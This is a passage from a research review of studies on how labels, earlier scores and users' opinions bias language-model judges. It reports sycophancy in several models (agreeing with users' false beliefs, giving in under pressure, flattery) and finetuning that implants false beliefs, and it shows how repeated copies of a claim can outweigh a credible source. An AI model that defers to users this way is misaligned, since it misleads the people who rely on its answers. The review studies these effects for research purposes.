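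Whole-number scores did not help, which suggests that the model did not benefit mainly from a warning about poor pages. The finer scores may have worked for the same reason as the random strings, by sorting documents into many small groups. However, the dataset excluded pages that scored below 3 out of 5, so there were few poor pages left to warn about. Quality labels might matter more in a similar test on unfiltered web text.

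### Why a tag can work where a notice fails

These results suggest that models learn to use a tag when the training data show how reliable it is, and that they tend not to apply a notice that merely says something is false, even when it is repeated many times. Slocum and colleagues put their notice in all 40,000 documents about a claim, but those documents all supported the claim, and nothing else in the finetuning data showed that it was wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues, by contrast, supplied answers that confirmed one tag and contradicted the other.

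Their experiment with varying reliability supports this explanation. A tag that was right half the time had no effect on the model, even though it appeared as often as a reliable one. The exception for egregious claims also fits, because much of what a model has already learned conflicts with an inverse cube law of gravity and so supports the notice. Model size probably doesn't explain the weak effect of the notices, since the tags had more effect on larger models and Slocum and colleagues used a model 25 times as large.

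The plain meaning of a label does have some effect, though. In a small additional experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not" and skipped the first stage, so the model could not learn how reliable the new labels were. It still absorbed the "is" definitions better when the questions asked for a name, but not when they asked about the person's life, such as the country where the person had lived.

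The notices may also have had an effect that the experiment could not detect. Slocum and colleagues found that 10,000 documents without notices were enough to implant the more plausible claims firmly, while belief in egregious claims kept growing as they added more. If a notice made each document only a quarter as effective, 40,000 documents with notices would have the same effect as 10,000 without. Belief in a plausible claim would then barely change, while belief in an egregious one would fall, as they found. If so, the two studies may not conflict, since the random tags also had only a small effect.

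Researchers could find out whether the notices have a hidden effect by repeating the experiment with 2,000 documents per claim, when the implanted beliefs were only beginning to form. To test the role of reliability, they could first train the model on other documents with the same notice, along with separate texts showing that their claims were false. If the notice then protected the model against new and plausible falsehoods, that would be strong evidence that the notice works only after the model has been trained on texts that confirm it.

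If reliability turns out to be what matters, leaving Wikipedia's tags in the training data would help most when other texts show that flagged passages are often wrong. Developers would also need to keep the tags on passages that proved correct, so the model could learn how often the tags are mistaken.

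## How labels of authorship and source change a model's judgment

Several teams have run label-swap tests in which the label names a text's author or publisher. The labels changed the models' judgments in most of these tests, but in one comparison they misled people and had almost no effect on models.

### Nationality

Deepseek Reasoner's conflicting ratings of the statement about Taiwan came from an experiment with 192,000 ratings. Germani and Spitale had o3-mini, Deepseek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large each write 50 short statements on each of 24 political and health topics, for a total of 4,800. Each of the four models then rated its agreement with every statement ten times, once with no author named and nine times with a label such as "a person from France" or the name of a model.

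Without labels, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater. It fell for all four models when the label was "a person from China". Deepseek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest average drop, at 6 percentage points. On politics and international relations, its agreement fell by 24 points and Grok 2's by 14, while Mistral's and o3-mini's fell by less than 5.

The Chinese label had no visible effect on ratings for environmental topics, and on the war in Gaza Deepseek Reasoner agreed slightly more with statements labelled as Chinese. An American label could also lower a rating. Grok 2 gave 95% to a statement in favour of universal public healthcare when the author was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from the USA", on the grounds that the statement didn't fit the American system. Germani and Spitale think the models expect people to share their government's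 position and mark down statements that depart from it.

That is a poor reason to disagree with a statement. People who contradict their own government often have little to gain by it, so the label might even count slightly in the statement's favour. The falls to 0% are extreme examples, though, and the averages better show the usual effect. Ratings without labels were already close to the maximum, so the experiment could detect labels that lower agreement more easily than labels that raise it.

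### Human and AI authors

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) asked 556 people and 13 models to choose which of two passages better matched a given style. One passage came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial story in 99 styles, and the other was GPT-4's version in the same style. The study used 30 of these pairs and showed them with no author labels, correct labels, or swapped labels.

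| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's passage | Models choosing GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and models' choices by 34.3. All 13 models showed a larger effect than people did. The effect on models was about as large with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", so the famous writer named in the original labels probably didn't cause the difference.

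In a second experiment, 14 models compared Queneau's passages with passages that each of the 14 had written. The net effect was 25.8 points and the verdict shift rate was 32.5%, so about 29% of verdicts moved towards the passage labelled as human and about 3% moved away from it. Because so few moved away, random variation probably explains only a small part of the shift.

The models' stated reasons often changed too. When a model discussed adherence to a style's rules under both sets of labels, its argument switched to favour the other passage in 30% of cases, compared with only 9% for arguments about clarity.

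One of the styles forbids the letter "e". The English translation of Queneau follows this rule, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. Models still chose GPT-4's version 64% of the time when it had the human label and 29% when it had the AI label. GPT-4o Mini praised it for leaving the letter out. People chose it 18% of the time with the human label and 39% with the AI label. Each percentage comes from fewer than 40 choices, but the contrast suggests that people were more likely than models to check the rule.

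People don't always favour work with a human label either. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers gave short stories an average rating of 4.72 when the label named a human author, 4.52 when it named an AI and 4.37 when there was no label. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with only about 250 readers, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Haverals and Martin found in people.

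### Names of models

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) studied labels that name a particular model. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote ten blog posts, and all three judged the 30 posts. The label "Claude" tended to help a post and the label "Gemini" tended to hurt it, whichever model had written it. Gemini chose its own posts as the best 45% of the time without labels, 11% with the correct label and 51% with the label "Claude".

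Labelling a text with the judging model's own name has no consistent effect across experiments. It raised scores in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, but three of the four models that Germani and Spitale tested agreed slightly less with statements labelled as their own. Saraf and colleagues also used only ten blog titles, too few to show reliably which names help. The large swings are better evidence that names matter than that any particular name helps.

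### News outlets and institutions

In an early study of conflicting evidence, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 pairs of web paragraphs with opposite answers to questions like whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They recorded which paragraph each model's answer followed. The models followed a paragraph more often when the researchers added an opening sentence saying it was about the question. Signs of quality that people look for, such as scientific references, made little difference or even made the models less likely to follow a paragraph. The experiment left out publishers' names and web addresses, so it tested authority in the text but not the publisher's reputation.

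A news outlet's reputation can strongly affect a model's judgment. Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) asked 12 models which of two news stories had higher journalistic standards. The stories had the same meaning but were labeled with different outlets' names. The larger models had strong preferences, and their rankings of the outlets mostly agreed.

Khan and colleagues then used real articles about 3,855 news events, with one article per event from each of a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models tended to choose articles from the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted with the names, and the models chose right-leaning articles more often when these carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Someone who saw only the choices made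 with correct labels could therefore conclude that the models preferred certain political arguments when they actually preferred certain outlets.

A logo can have the same effect as a name. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, tested vision-language models, which read images as well as text, on screenshots of invented news articles. They changed only the newspaper's name at the top and asked whether the source was credible. The probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B would answer yes ranged from over 99% for the *New York Times* to about 1% for the *National Enquirer*. The model's ranking of eight outlets correlated with professional ratings at 0.88.

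The researchers also wrote a careful and a sensational version of each article, with the same facts. The probability of a yes was about 83% for the sensational version in a respected newspaper and about 27% for the careful version in a tabloid. By their measure, the outlet counted 1.8 times as much as the content, and it counted more than the content in five of the seven models tested. The reporter's name and an authority quoted in the text had little effect in most models, which fits what Wan and colleagues found for references.

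This is weaker evidence of deference than it looks, because the question was about the source. A reader who knows the *National Enquirer* should not call it credible after one careful article. The ratio of 1.8 also depends on the materials, and the content would presumably have counted for more if an article had contained obvious falsehoods. When Liao and Cao asked whether the article cited specific sources or records, the model's answers depended on the content and hardly at all on the outlet, which shows that it could distinguish the two versions.

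Institutional labels also affect how models judge scientific papers. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes a simulated peer review in which the experimenters randomly assigned authors' names and institutions to papers. Papers labeled with less prestigious institutions received lower quality scores in every field.

### Repetition can outweigh a better source

Real news outlets have political leanings and years of coverage, so it is hard to tell what a model is reacting to when it sees their names. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided this problem by inventing both the facts and the sources. They gave 13 openly available models two tables that disagreed on one detail, such as a fictional person's nationality, and asked a multiple-choice question about it. They then added a source to each table and measured how much the probability of each answer changed.

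Models preferred government agencies to newspapers and newspapers to individuals. This order was fairly consistent, with 11 of the 13 models favouring government agencies and newspapers over named people and social media users. The models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. An individual's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

The preference for institutions disappeared when a claim appeared twice. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users in three ways:

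- Two users each supplied a table with the same claim. All the models now favoured the users, and the average shift in probability was 34 percentage points.
- One user supplied the same table twice. All the models again favoured the user, with an average shift of 30 points.
- A single table named two users as its sources. The models still favoured the agency, and the average shift was only 6 points.

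The models thus reacted much more to repeated text than to the number of people behind a claim. Bayes' rule gives a very different result. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that an agency is right 90% of the time and a user 60%, and that their errors are independent. The odds that the agency is right start at 9 to 1, and each user who disagrees divides them by 1.5, so they fall to 6 to 1 with one user and 4 to 1 with two. A second copy from the same user should leave them at 6 to 1. It would take six independent users to outweigh the agency.

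Systems that search the web before answering may be vulnerable to this, since many sites copy the same story. Telling models to consider the sources' credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect much further in one model by training it.

### When labels mislead people more than models

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 505 people rated the logic of comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each person saw either no labels or the same label on every comment, naming the author as a human, an AI or a mixture of the two. The researchers gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same comments, labels and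 five-point scale.

People rated the fallacious comments 2.40 on average without a label and 2.53 with an AI label, but 3.35 with a human label. They rated the sound comments about the same whatever the label, at 3.84 on average. Those who saw the labels "human" or "human with AI assistance" also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less critically.

The three models' ratings hardly changed. Comparisons between individual labels showed no significant differences, and the label did not affect how much the models penalised fallacies. The results were similar when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step or act as experts, and when they tested two smaller open models.

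The models' stability did not make them better judges overall. Without labels, people rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones, compared with 1.2 points for Gemini and only about 0.7 for GPT-5.2 and Claude. This comparison is rough because people and models may use the scale differently. People separated good arguments from bad ones best without a label and worst with the reassuring human label, which shrank their gap to 0.5 points.

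### Why the results differ

Newer models may be less affected by labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, showed by far the largest effect in Haverals and Martin's experiment. But age can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the stable models in the fallacy experiment, yet chose its own blog posts 11% or 51% of the time depending on the label. Size can strengthen the effect. Khan and colleagues, like Liao and Cao, found that larger models had stronger preferences between news outlets, perhaps because they have more information about the outlets' reputations. None of the experiments included the strongest models of late 2026.

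The format of the question probably matters more. Saraf and colleagues asked for both a favourite and ratings of the same blog posts, and the labels moved the votes by up to 50 percentage points but the ratings by at most 12. Such a gap is expected when texts are close in quality. If a judge rates two posts at 80 and 81 out of 100, a label that adds 2 points to the first barely changes its rating but reverses the choice. If the ratings were 70 and 81, the same label would leave the choice unchanged.

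Asking a model to choose also puts two contrasting labels side by side, whereas Nahar and colleagues showed the models one comment and one label at a time. A five-point scale may also hide small shifts. But ratings don't guarantee stability. Germani and Spitale used them and still found large drops on some topics.

Labels can also overturn fairly clear preferences. Without labels, the models Haverals and Martin tested chose GPT-4's passages about half the time overall, but their preferences varied by style. For science fiction, the models chose GPT-4's passage 79% of the time without labels and 46% with correct ones.

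Nahar and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the task. A fallacy is an error in the argument itself, while literary style is partly a matter of taste. Questions about trust are even closer to being questions about the author. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites research in which both people and model judges trusted identical content more when it was labeled as coming from a human.

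The rule against the letter "e" is a problem for this explanation, because the rule is objective and the label still changed the models' choices. Language models have often been bad at tasks involving individual letters, so they may have been unable to judge the content reliably enough to weigh it against the label. If so, the important difference is whether the model can do the check, and objective tasks are safer only when it can. People differed from the models, since they could spot the fallacies without labels but still accepted many that were attributed to a human.

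The experiments differ in too many ways to separate these explanations. A more decisive test would give the same models the same texts and labels and ask for a choice in some runs and separate ratings in others.

### When a source label deserves weight

A source label is most useful when the text can't settle the question. Nothing in Schuster and colleagues' tables showed which nationality was right, so it was reasonable to prefer a civil registry to an anonymous user. Declining to answer would also have been reasonable, but most models rarely did so when they had the option.

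The models that Khan and colleagues tested sometimes considered whether a labelled source suited the topic. When choosing papers for a seminar, they picked the one labelled as from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the topic was health, but only 19% of the time if it was computer vision. This is better than applying a fixed ranking of journals by fame. The models used credentials less consistently, since an outlet's age could affect their choices differently depending on whether the prompt gave its age in years or its founding date.

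A competent judge of logic or style gains little from knowing who wrote a text, because everything relevant is in the text itself. The author's nationality, for example, is no reason to agree or disagree with an argument. Peer review is harder because reviewers usually can't check how the researchers collected their data, and an institution's record might be weak evidence about that. But the institution may also be prestigious because its papers are clear and well designed, and the reviewer can already see those qualities in the paper and shouldn't count them twice.

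The label also has to be genuine, and a model can misjudge whether it is. One model that Khan and colleagues tested preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its name but only 53% under its social media handle, which the model may not have recognised. A model can also make the opposite mistake and trust a false story because a forger has put a trusted newspaper's name on it. If a newspaper is right 95% of the time but a fifth of the screenshots that carry its name are forgeries with false stories, a story in such a screenshot is true only 76% of the time.

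## How earlier verdicts and users' opinions pull a model's judgment

An earlier reviewer's score or a user's stated opinion is an explicit judgment, unlike a source label. Anchoring is when an earlier score or verdict shifts a new judgment towards it. Sycophancy is adjusting an answer towards what the user appears to believe or want.

Psychologists first described anchoring in people. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimate what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The average guess was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, although the number on the wheel was unrelated to the answer. A reviewer's score usually carries some information, so it is harder to say when it influences a judgment too much.

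### Failing scores from an earlier attempt

Some systems send a text back for revision when a model judge scores it too low, and the old score may still be in the prompt when the judge sees the next version. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested what the old score does. They had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was the pass mark. The texts covered summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions, and GPT-5.2 had written them to be competent but not exceptional. The judges saw each text with three different prompts:

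1. The first prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide.
2. The second added a note that the text was a revision.
3. The third added the note, an attempt number and a "prior score" that the researchers had picked at random between 0 and 3.99.

The prior score was therefore always a fail, regardless of the text. The researchers ran every combination of model, text and prompt 100 times at each of four temperatures. That made 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 returned a usable score.

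Their main measure, the total effect, is the mean score with the third prompt minus the mean score with the first. The table shows it alongside the change in how often texts passed:

| Model | Total effect on score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −9 |
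| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4 |

Seven of the eight models scored the texts lower with the metadata. The effect on Llama 3.1 8B and the last two changes in pass rate were too small to distinguish from zero. A small drop in score can still matter if many texts are near the pass mark, as Gemma's results show.

The drop averaged only 0.05 points for code review but about 0.3 for the other three kinds of task. Code may be easier to check objectively, but that can't be the whole reason, because factual questions can also be checked objectively and they had the largest drop.

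With only 20 texts, the averages are rough. Claude's drop could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.14. The third prompt differs from the second in the attempt count as well as the score, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Every prior score was a fail, so the experiment also doesn't show whether a high score would have raised the judges' scores.

### Does the size of the earlier score matter?

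Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether a model judge treats an earlier score as evidence by having GPT-4.1 score one piece of creative writing. The model gave the piece 5.00 on average with no metadata, 4.80 with the note about revision and 4.36 with a prior score. With a prior score, the probability that the model's score would start with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7% to almost 100%. That probability was practically the same whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9, although a 1.0 should have lowered the model's score much more than a 3.9 if the model had treated it as evidence.

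The researchers call this response threshold-like. A failing score changed the judgment, but how badly the earlier attempt had failed made little difference. GPT-4.1 may have been reacting simply to the fact that the earlier attempt was rejected.

The evidence for this pattern is thin, though. The probabilities concern only the first digit, so they wouldn't reveal a move from 4.2 to 4.6. Of three Llama models that took the same test, only the smallest showed a similar pattern, and more weakly. In a separate test on a summary, GPT-4.1's score did depend on the size of the prior score, rising by about 0.27 for each extra point. (A warning to ignore the metadata removed that dependence but not the overall drop.)

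### Wrong labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used data from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had labeled 441 samples as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had got 219 right and 222 wrong, and the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to judge them again.

GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the classifier's 222 mistakes by itself, but only 25 when the prompt included the classifier's wrong label, a drop of 48%. For the 219 samples that the classifier had labeled correctly, the researchers made up a wrong label. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these samples correctly by itself, and it switched to the made-up label in 17 of those cases, or about 10%.

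These figures measure only the harm from following labels. Alone, GPT-4.1 was right on 215 of the 441 samples, slightly fewer than the older classifier, so it might have done better overall if it had always seen the classifier's actual label. The researchers never showed it a correct label, so the gain is unknown. It may have been small, because the two models often made the same mistakes. Even without seeing the classifier's label, GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong one for 146 of the 222 samples, so agreement between the two was weak evidence that a label was correct.

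### A correct score in peer review

Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, studied a correct anchor. They used 98 health papers that a British university had assessed internally, in the style of the national exercise that grades university research. Two to four specialists had scored each paper, and the researchers rounded the average to a whole number from 1 to 4. Three models then wrote reviews with scores, with and without the specialists' score in the prompt.

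The supplied score made the models more accurate in all seven set-ups. Llama 3.1 405B matched the specialists on 84% of papers with the score and 64% without it. The smallest gain was from 49% to 55%, for Llama 3.1 8B with one version of the prompt.

The models did not simply copy the score they were given. When Preiss and Yang supplied each of the four possible scores in turn, the final score matched the supplied one only 32% of the time. A model unaffected by the supplied score would match it 25% of the time, because its own score would always equal one of the four. The models may have departed from the low scores because most of these papers deserved about a 3.

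The written reasons changed along with the scores. When Llama 3.1 8B corrected a score that had been too low, its review contained more praise and less criticism. When it lowered a score that had been too high, its review made fewer claims about novelty and world-leading quality. When the score stayed wrong, the wording mostly changed less or changed in the opposite direction.

A review would likely fit its score whatever moved the score, so this doesn't prove that the supplied number shaped the reasons directly. Chance may also have played a large part. The reported totals imply that about 50 of the 144 scores that were right with no score in the prompt became wrong when the right score was added. If that many scores could change from right to wrong, some of the corrections were probably due to chance too.

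The models' reasons also still differed from the specialists'. Across the set-ups, when a model correctly lowered its score, its review covered only about 24% of the specialists' criticisms, compared with about 76% of their praise when it correctly raised its score. A reader could easily take a review with a lowered score as independent support for that score, although the model had mostly found different faults from the specialists.

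### When the user has an opinion

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, an early study of sycophancy, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran what was in effect a label-swap test. They asked five AI assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems. They sometimes added that the user really liked the text or had written it, and sometimes that the user disliked it or had not written it. The comments were more positive in the first case and more negative in the second, although the text was the same.

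Even a user's hesitant opinion affected factual answers. When the user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest fall for Llama 2 and the smallest for GPT-4. In another test, the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 then wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Developers have since replaced all five assistants, so these figures describe older models.

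Sharma and colleagues suspected that preference training was partly responsible for models' tendency to agree with users. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and friendliness to the user's views. The pairs came from a public dataset in which people had marked the answer they preferred. Agreement with the user was among the best predictors of people's choices, but its effect was small, as no feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

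### How training turns a mild preference into a habit

Developers usually train a reward model on such comparisons, which learns to predict the answers people prefer and gives each answer a score, or reward. They then adjust the language model so that answers with high rewards become more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this increases agreement with false beliefs. In the idealised form of the training that they analyse:

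new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and before this training the model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user otherwise. Suppose also that people who compare the two kinds of answer prefer the agreeing one 60% of the time. The usual method for fitting a reward model sets the difference in reward to the logarithm of the odds, which is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 for every unit of β:

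| β | Probability that the model agrees |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

A modest bias in the comparisons can therefore produce a strong bias in the model. By the same arithmetic, if people preferred the correction 60% of the time, agreement would fall to about 3% at β = 5.

Real rewards differ from answer to answer, so Shapira and colleagues give a more general condition. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(β × reward) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections. With gentle training this amounts to comparing average rewards, but with harder training the best-rewarded answers dominate, so a few very persuasive agreeing answers can outweigh corrections that score better on average. If the model almost never agrees with a particular false belief before training, training has little to amplify.

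Shapira and colleagues often found such gaps in reward, and the gaps predicted which way the model's behaviour moved. Sharma and colleagues had seen something similar in the reward model for Claude 2. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction for 95% of misconceptions. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

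Some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with this reward model. But two forms decreased when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before this training, so pretraining and earlier finetuning must have contributed.

### How much do people reward agreement?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta rechecked the preference data. They graded how much the answers in three datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user was right. In the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than its rival did in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%. Excluding ties, the answer that agreed more was preferred 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the example above. The figure was also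 59% for votes on the public site Chatbot Arena, but only about 52% for Community Alignment, a dataset that samples people from five countries.

Much of this was a preference for answers that agreed with users who were right. When users were wrong, the results differed between datasets. For invalid claims about morals or personal relationships, the more agreeable answer's win rate was 23 percentage points above its loss rate in Chatbot Arena, but slightly below it in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that people generally like flattery.

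A reward model could still learn to reward agreement itself, much as a classifier can learn to flag every comment with the word "stupid". If most users' claims are correct, answers that agree with them will usually be better, so the model may use agreement as a shortcut. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it.

They did find two other sources of unwarranted agreement. One is the written criteria followed by model judges, which developers increasingly use to supply rewards in training. A small Llama model trained with criteria that stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with criteria that played those values down. The researchers deliberately chose values likely to have this effect, so typical criteria may do less harm. The other source is personal information. Placing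 a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models.

### How far current models follow the user

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure how much the support a model expresses for a claim depends on the user's apparent view. They collected 349 claims on subjects such as history, nutrition and politics. For each claim, two language models wrote about 32 prompts in which the user seemed to believe it, doubt it or have no view. Two judges then estimated how probable the user seemed to think the claim was, and how probable the tested model's answer made it sound. For each claim, the researchers fitted a line:

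log-odds in the answer = constant + slope × log-odds in the prompt

The Pander Score is the average slope multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means the user's view makes no difference on average, and 100 means the model's answer moves as far as the user's view does. Suppose a model gives a claim a 50% chance of being true when the user is neutral. If the user is 90% sure the claim is true, a model with a score of 28 would answer as though the chance were 65%, and a model with a score of 70 as though it were 82%.

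| Model | Score in conversation | Score when given a task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Inkling | 18 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

All 18 models in the study, the flagship models of August 2026, deferred more when the user asked for a piece of work than when the user asked a question. Going along with a task's assumptions is often harmless, as when a student needs talking points for one side of a debate. Botas and colleagues therefore counted only tasks where the truth of the claim mattered. Their example is a doctor who asserts that a patient's symptoms indicate no serious risk and wants a report recommending discharge.

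A model can complete a task while correcting a false assumption in the request. When a prompt asked for a sign with an exaggerated health figure, Grok 4.6 repeated the figure, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected one.

A model's overall score can be near zero because opposite tendencies cancel out. In conversation, Claude Fable 5 scored 17 on moral claims but −8 on contested social science, where it leaned slightly away from the user's view. The scores also depend on the prompts. Every model's conversational score was 8 to 22 points higher on the prompts GPT-5.4-mini wrote than on those Gemini 3 Flash wrote. The ranking of the models is more reliable than their exact scores because it changed little between the two sets of prompts.

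### Ten turns of pressure

The Pander Score covers a single reply, but users often push back. In *FIGS*, a benchmark by Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), a language model plays a user who sends five messages and adapts to the tested model's replies. In one example, the user is a team lead who is sure that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help with a complaint. A judge reads the whole conversation and decides whether the tested model gave in, flattered the user or treated an unproven accusation as fact.

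| Model | Conversations with a sycophantic failure |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64% |
| Kimi K3 | 60% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27% |
| Grok 4.6 | 26% |

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, when only one made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fail, kept that one. About two-thirds of the failures were mild, such as one sentence of undeserved praise. The most common failure was giving up a supported position under pressure alone, which happened in a third of the conversations on average.

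The two benchmarks rank some of the same models very differently. Grok 4.6 followed the user's view more than GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in single replies, but failed at most half as often as they did in the longer conversations. Timing may explain part of this, since 94% of the failures came after the first reply, where the Pander Score would not detect them. FIGS also differs in that it is mostly about users' own work and relationships, and its judge counts flattery too. A developer who tested for only one kind of sycophancy could miss the other.

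### Following a person and following a record

"An earlier reviewer gave this 2 out of 5" and "I'd give this 2 out of 5" might lower a model's score by the same amount, but for different reasons. In sycophancy, the model shifts its judgment toward the user's opinion, so the judgment should change when a user with a different opinion asks. Anchoring is a shift toward an earlier verdict, and it can happen even when nobody in the conversation wants a particular result. Kapetanovic and colleagues used prompts in which no user expressed a view about the text, so agreement with the user can't explain the lower scores.

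Pulipaka and colleagues draw on a distinction from social psychology between conforming to be accepted and conforming because other people's views are evidence. Preference training encourages something like the first in models. Anchoring looks more like the second, although in the wheel-of-fortune experiment a random number pulled people's estimates even though it was not evidence.

None of these studies set the user's opinion against an earlier verdict, which could separate sycophancy from anchoring. For example, the user might say, "A reviewer gave this essay 2 out of 5, but I'd give it 4." A sycophantic model should then score the essay higher than it would with no opinions in the prompt, and a model that anchors on the reviewer's score should score it lower.

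### When the model should change its mind

Users are usually the best authority on their own preferences and experiences, and they may know facts that the model doesn't. In the missed-deadline example, the model should change its answer if it sees a verified message in which the colleague admits to the delay, but not if the user only says "I need you to take my side." An unsupported opinion deserves weight if the user has expert knowledge of the question, but very little if the subject is well documented and the user gives no reasons, and repeating the opinion adds no weight.

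A model can resist pressure without becoming stubborn. FIGS includes about 55 scenarios in which the user brings good new evidence, and the judge never faulted any of the eight models for refusing to update, even when they were instructed to put accuracy first. But the scenarios may have been too easy to reveal stubbornness.

How much weight an earlier score deserves depends on whether the reviewer saw the same text, how accurate such reviewers are, and whether they tend to make the same mistakes as the model. If an equally accurate and independent reviewer gave the same text a 2 and the model's own assessment is 4, the best estimate is about 3. That is a larger shift than any Kapetanovic and colleagues reported. The judges in their study went wrong because the scores were random, which the judges had no way to detect, and because the prompt presented the scores as being for an earlier attempt.

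Whether the model should take the earlier score into account also depends on what the new score is for. It should if someone wants a single best estimate. But if a person or program is going to average the two scores, the model should report only its own assessment, because otherwise the earlier score counts twice. For example, if the earlier score is 2 and the model's own assessment is 4, the average should be 3. If the earlier score pulls the model's score down to 3, the average is 2.5.

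## How hedges, confident wording and prompt format affect answers

A reviewer who writes "I think this figure may be wrong" is making a weaker claim than one who writes "this figure is wrong", so a model has a reason to treat the two comments differently. Labeling multiple-choice options 1 to 4 instead of A to D gives the model no reason to choose a different answer. Experiments on hedges therefore help show how models weigh markup, while experiments on layout mostly show how much answers vary without good reason.

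### Certainty phrases in questions

*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023), an early study of phrases that express doubt or certainty, added 50 of them to trivia questions. GPT-3 had to continue prompts such as "What is the capital of France? I think it's". On average, it was right 47% of the time after phrases that expressed doubt and 40% after phrases that expressed certainty. On one set of questions, it scored 42% after "I'm certain it's", 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's" and 63% with no phrase. Doubt was less harmful than certainty but usually didn't help.

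Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the kind of text used for pretraining. On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, phrases such as "I'm sure" were more than twice as common in questions as in answers (280 and 104 per million words). People asking for help often wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error". Phrases such as "it could be" were about twice as common in answers. GPT-3 may therefore have continued a confident phrase as someone who didn't know the answer would. This is only a correlation, since the researchers didn't train a model on text that used these phrases differently.

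GPT-4 showed a smaller gap on one question set, with 82% after hedges and 79% after confident phrases. In all these prompts, the phrase introduced the model's own answer rather than commenting on somebody else's claim, so the experiment doesn't show how models judge hedged text.

### Hedged answers and model judges

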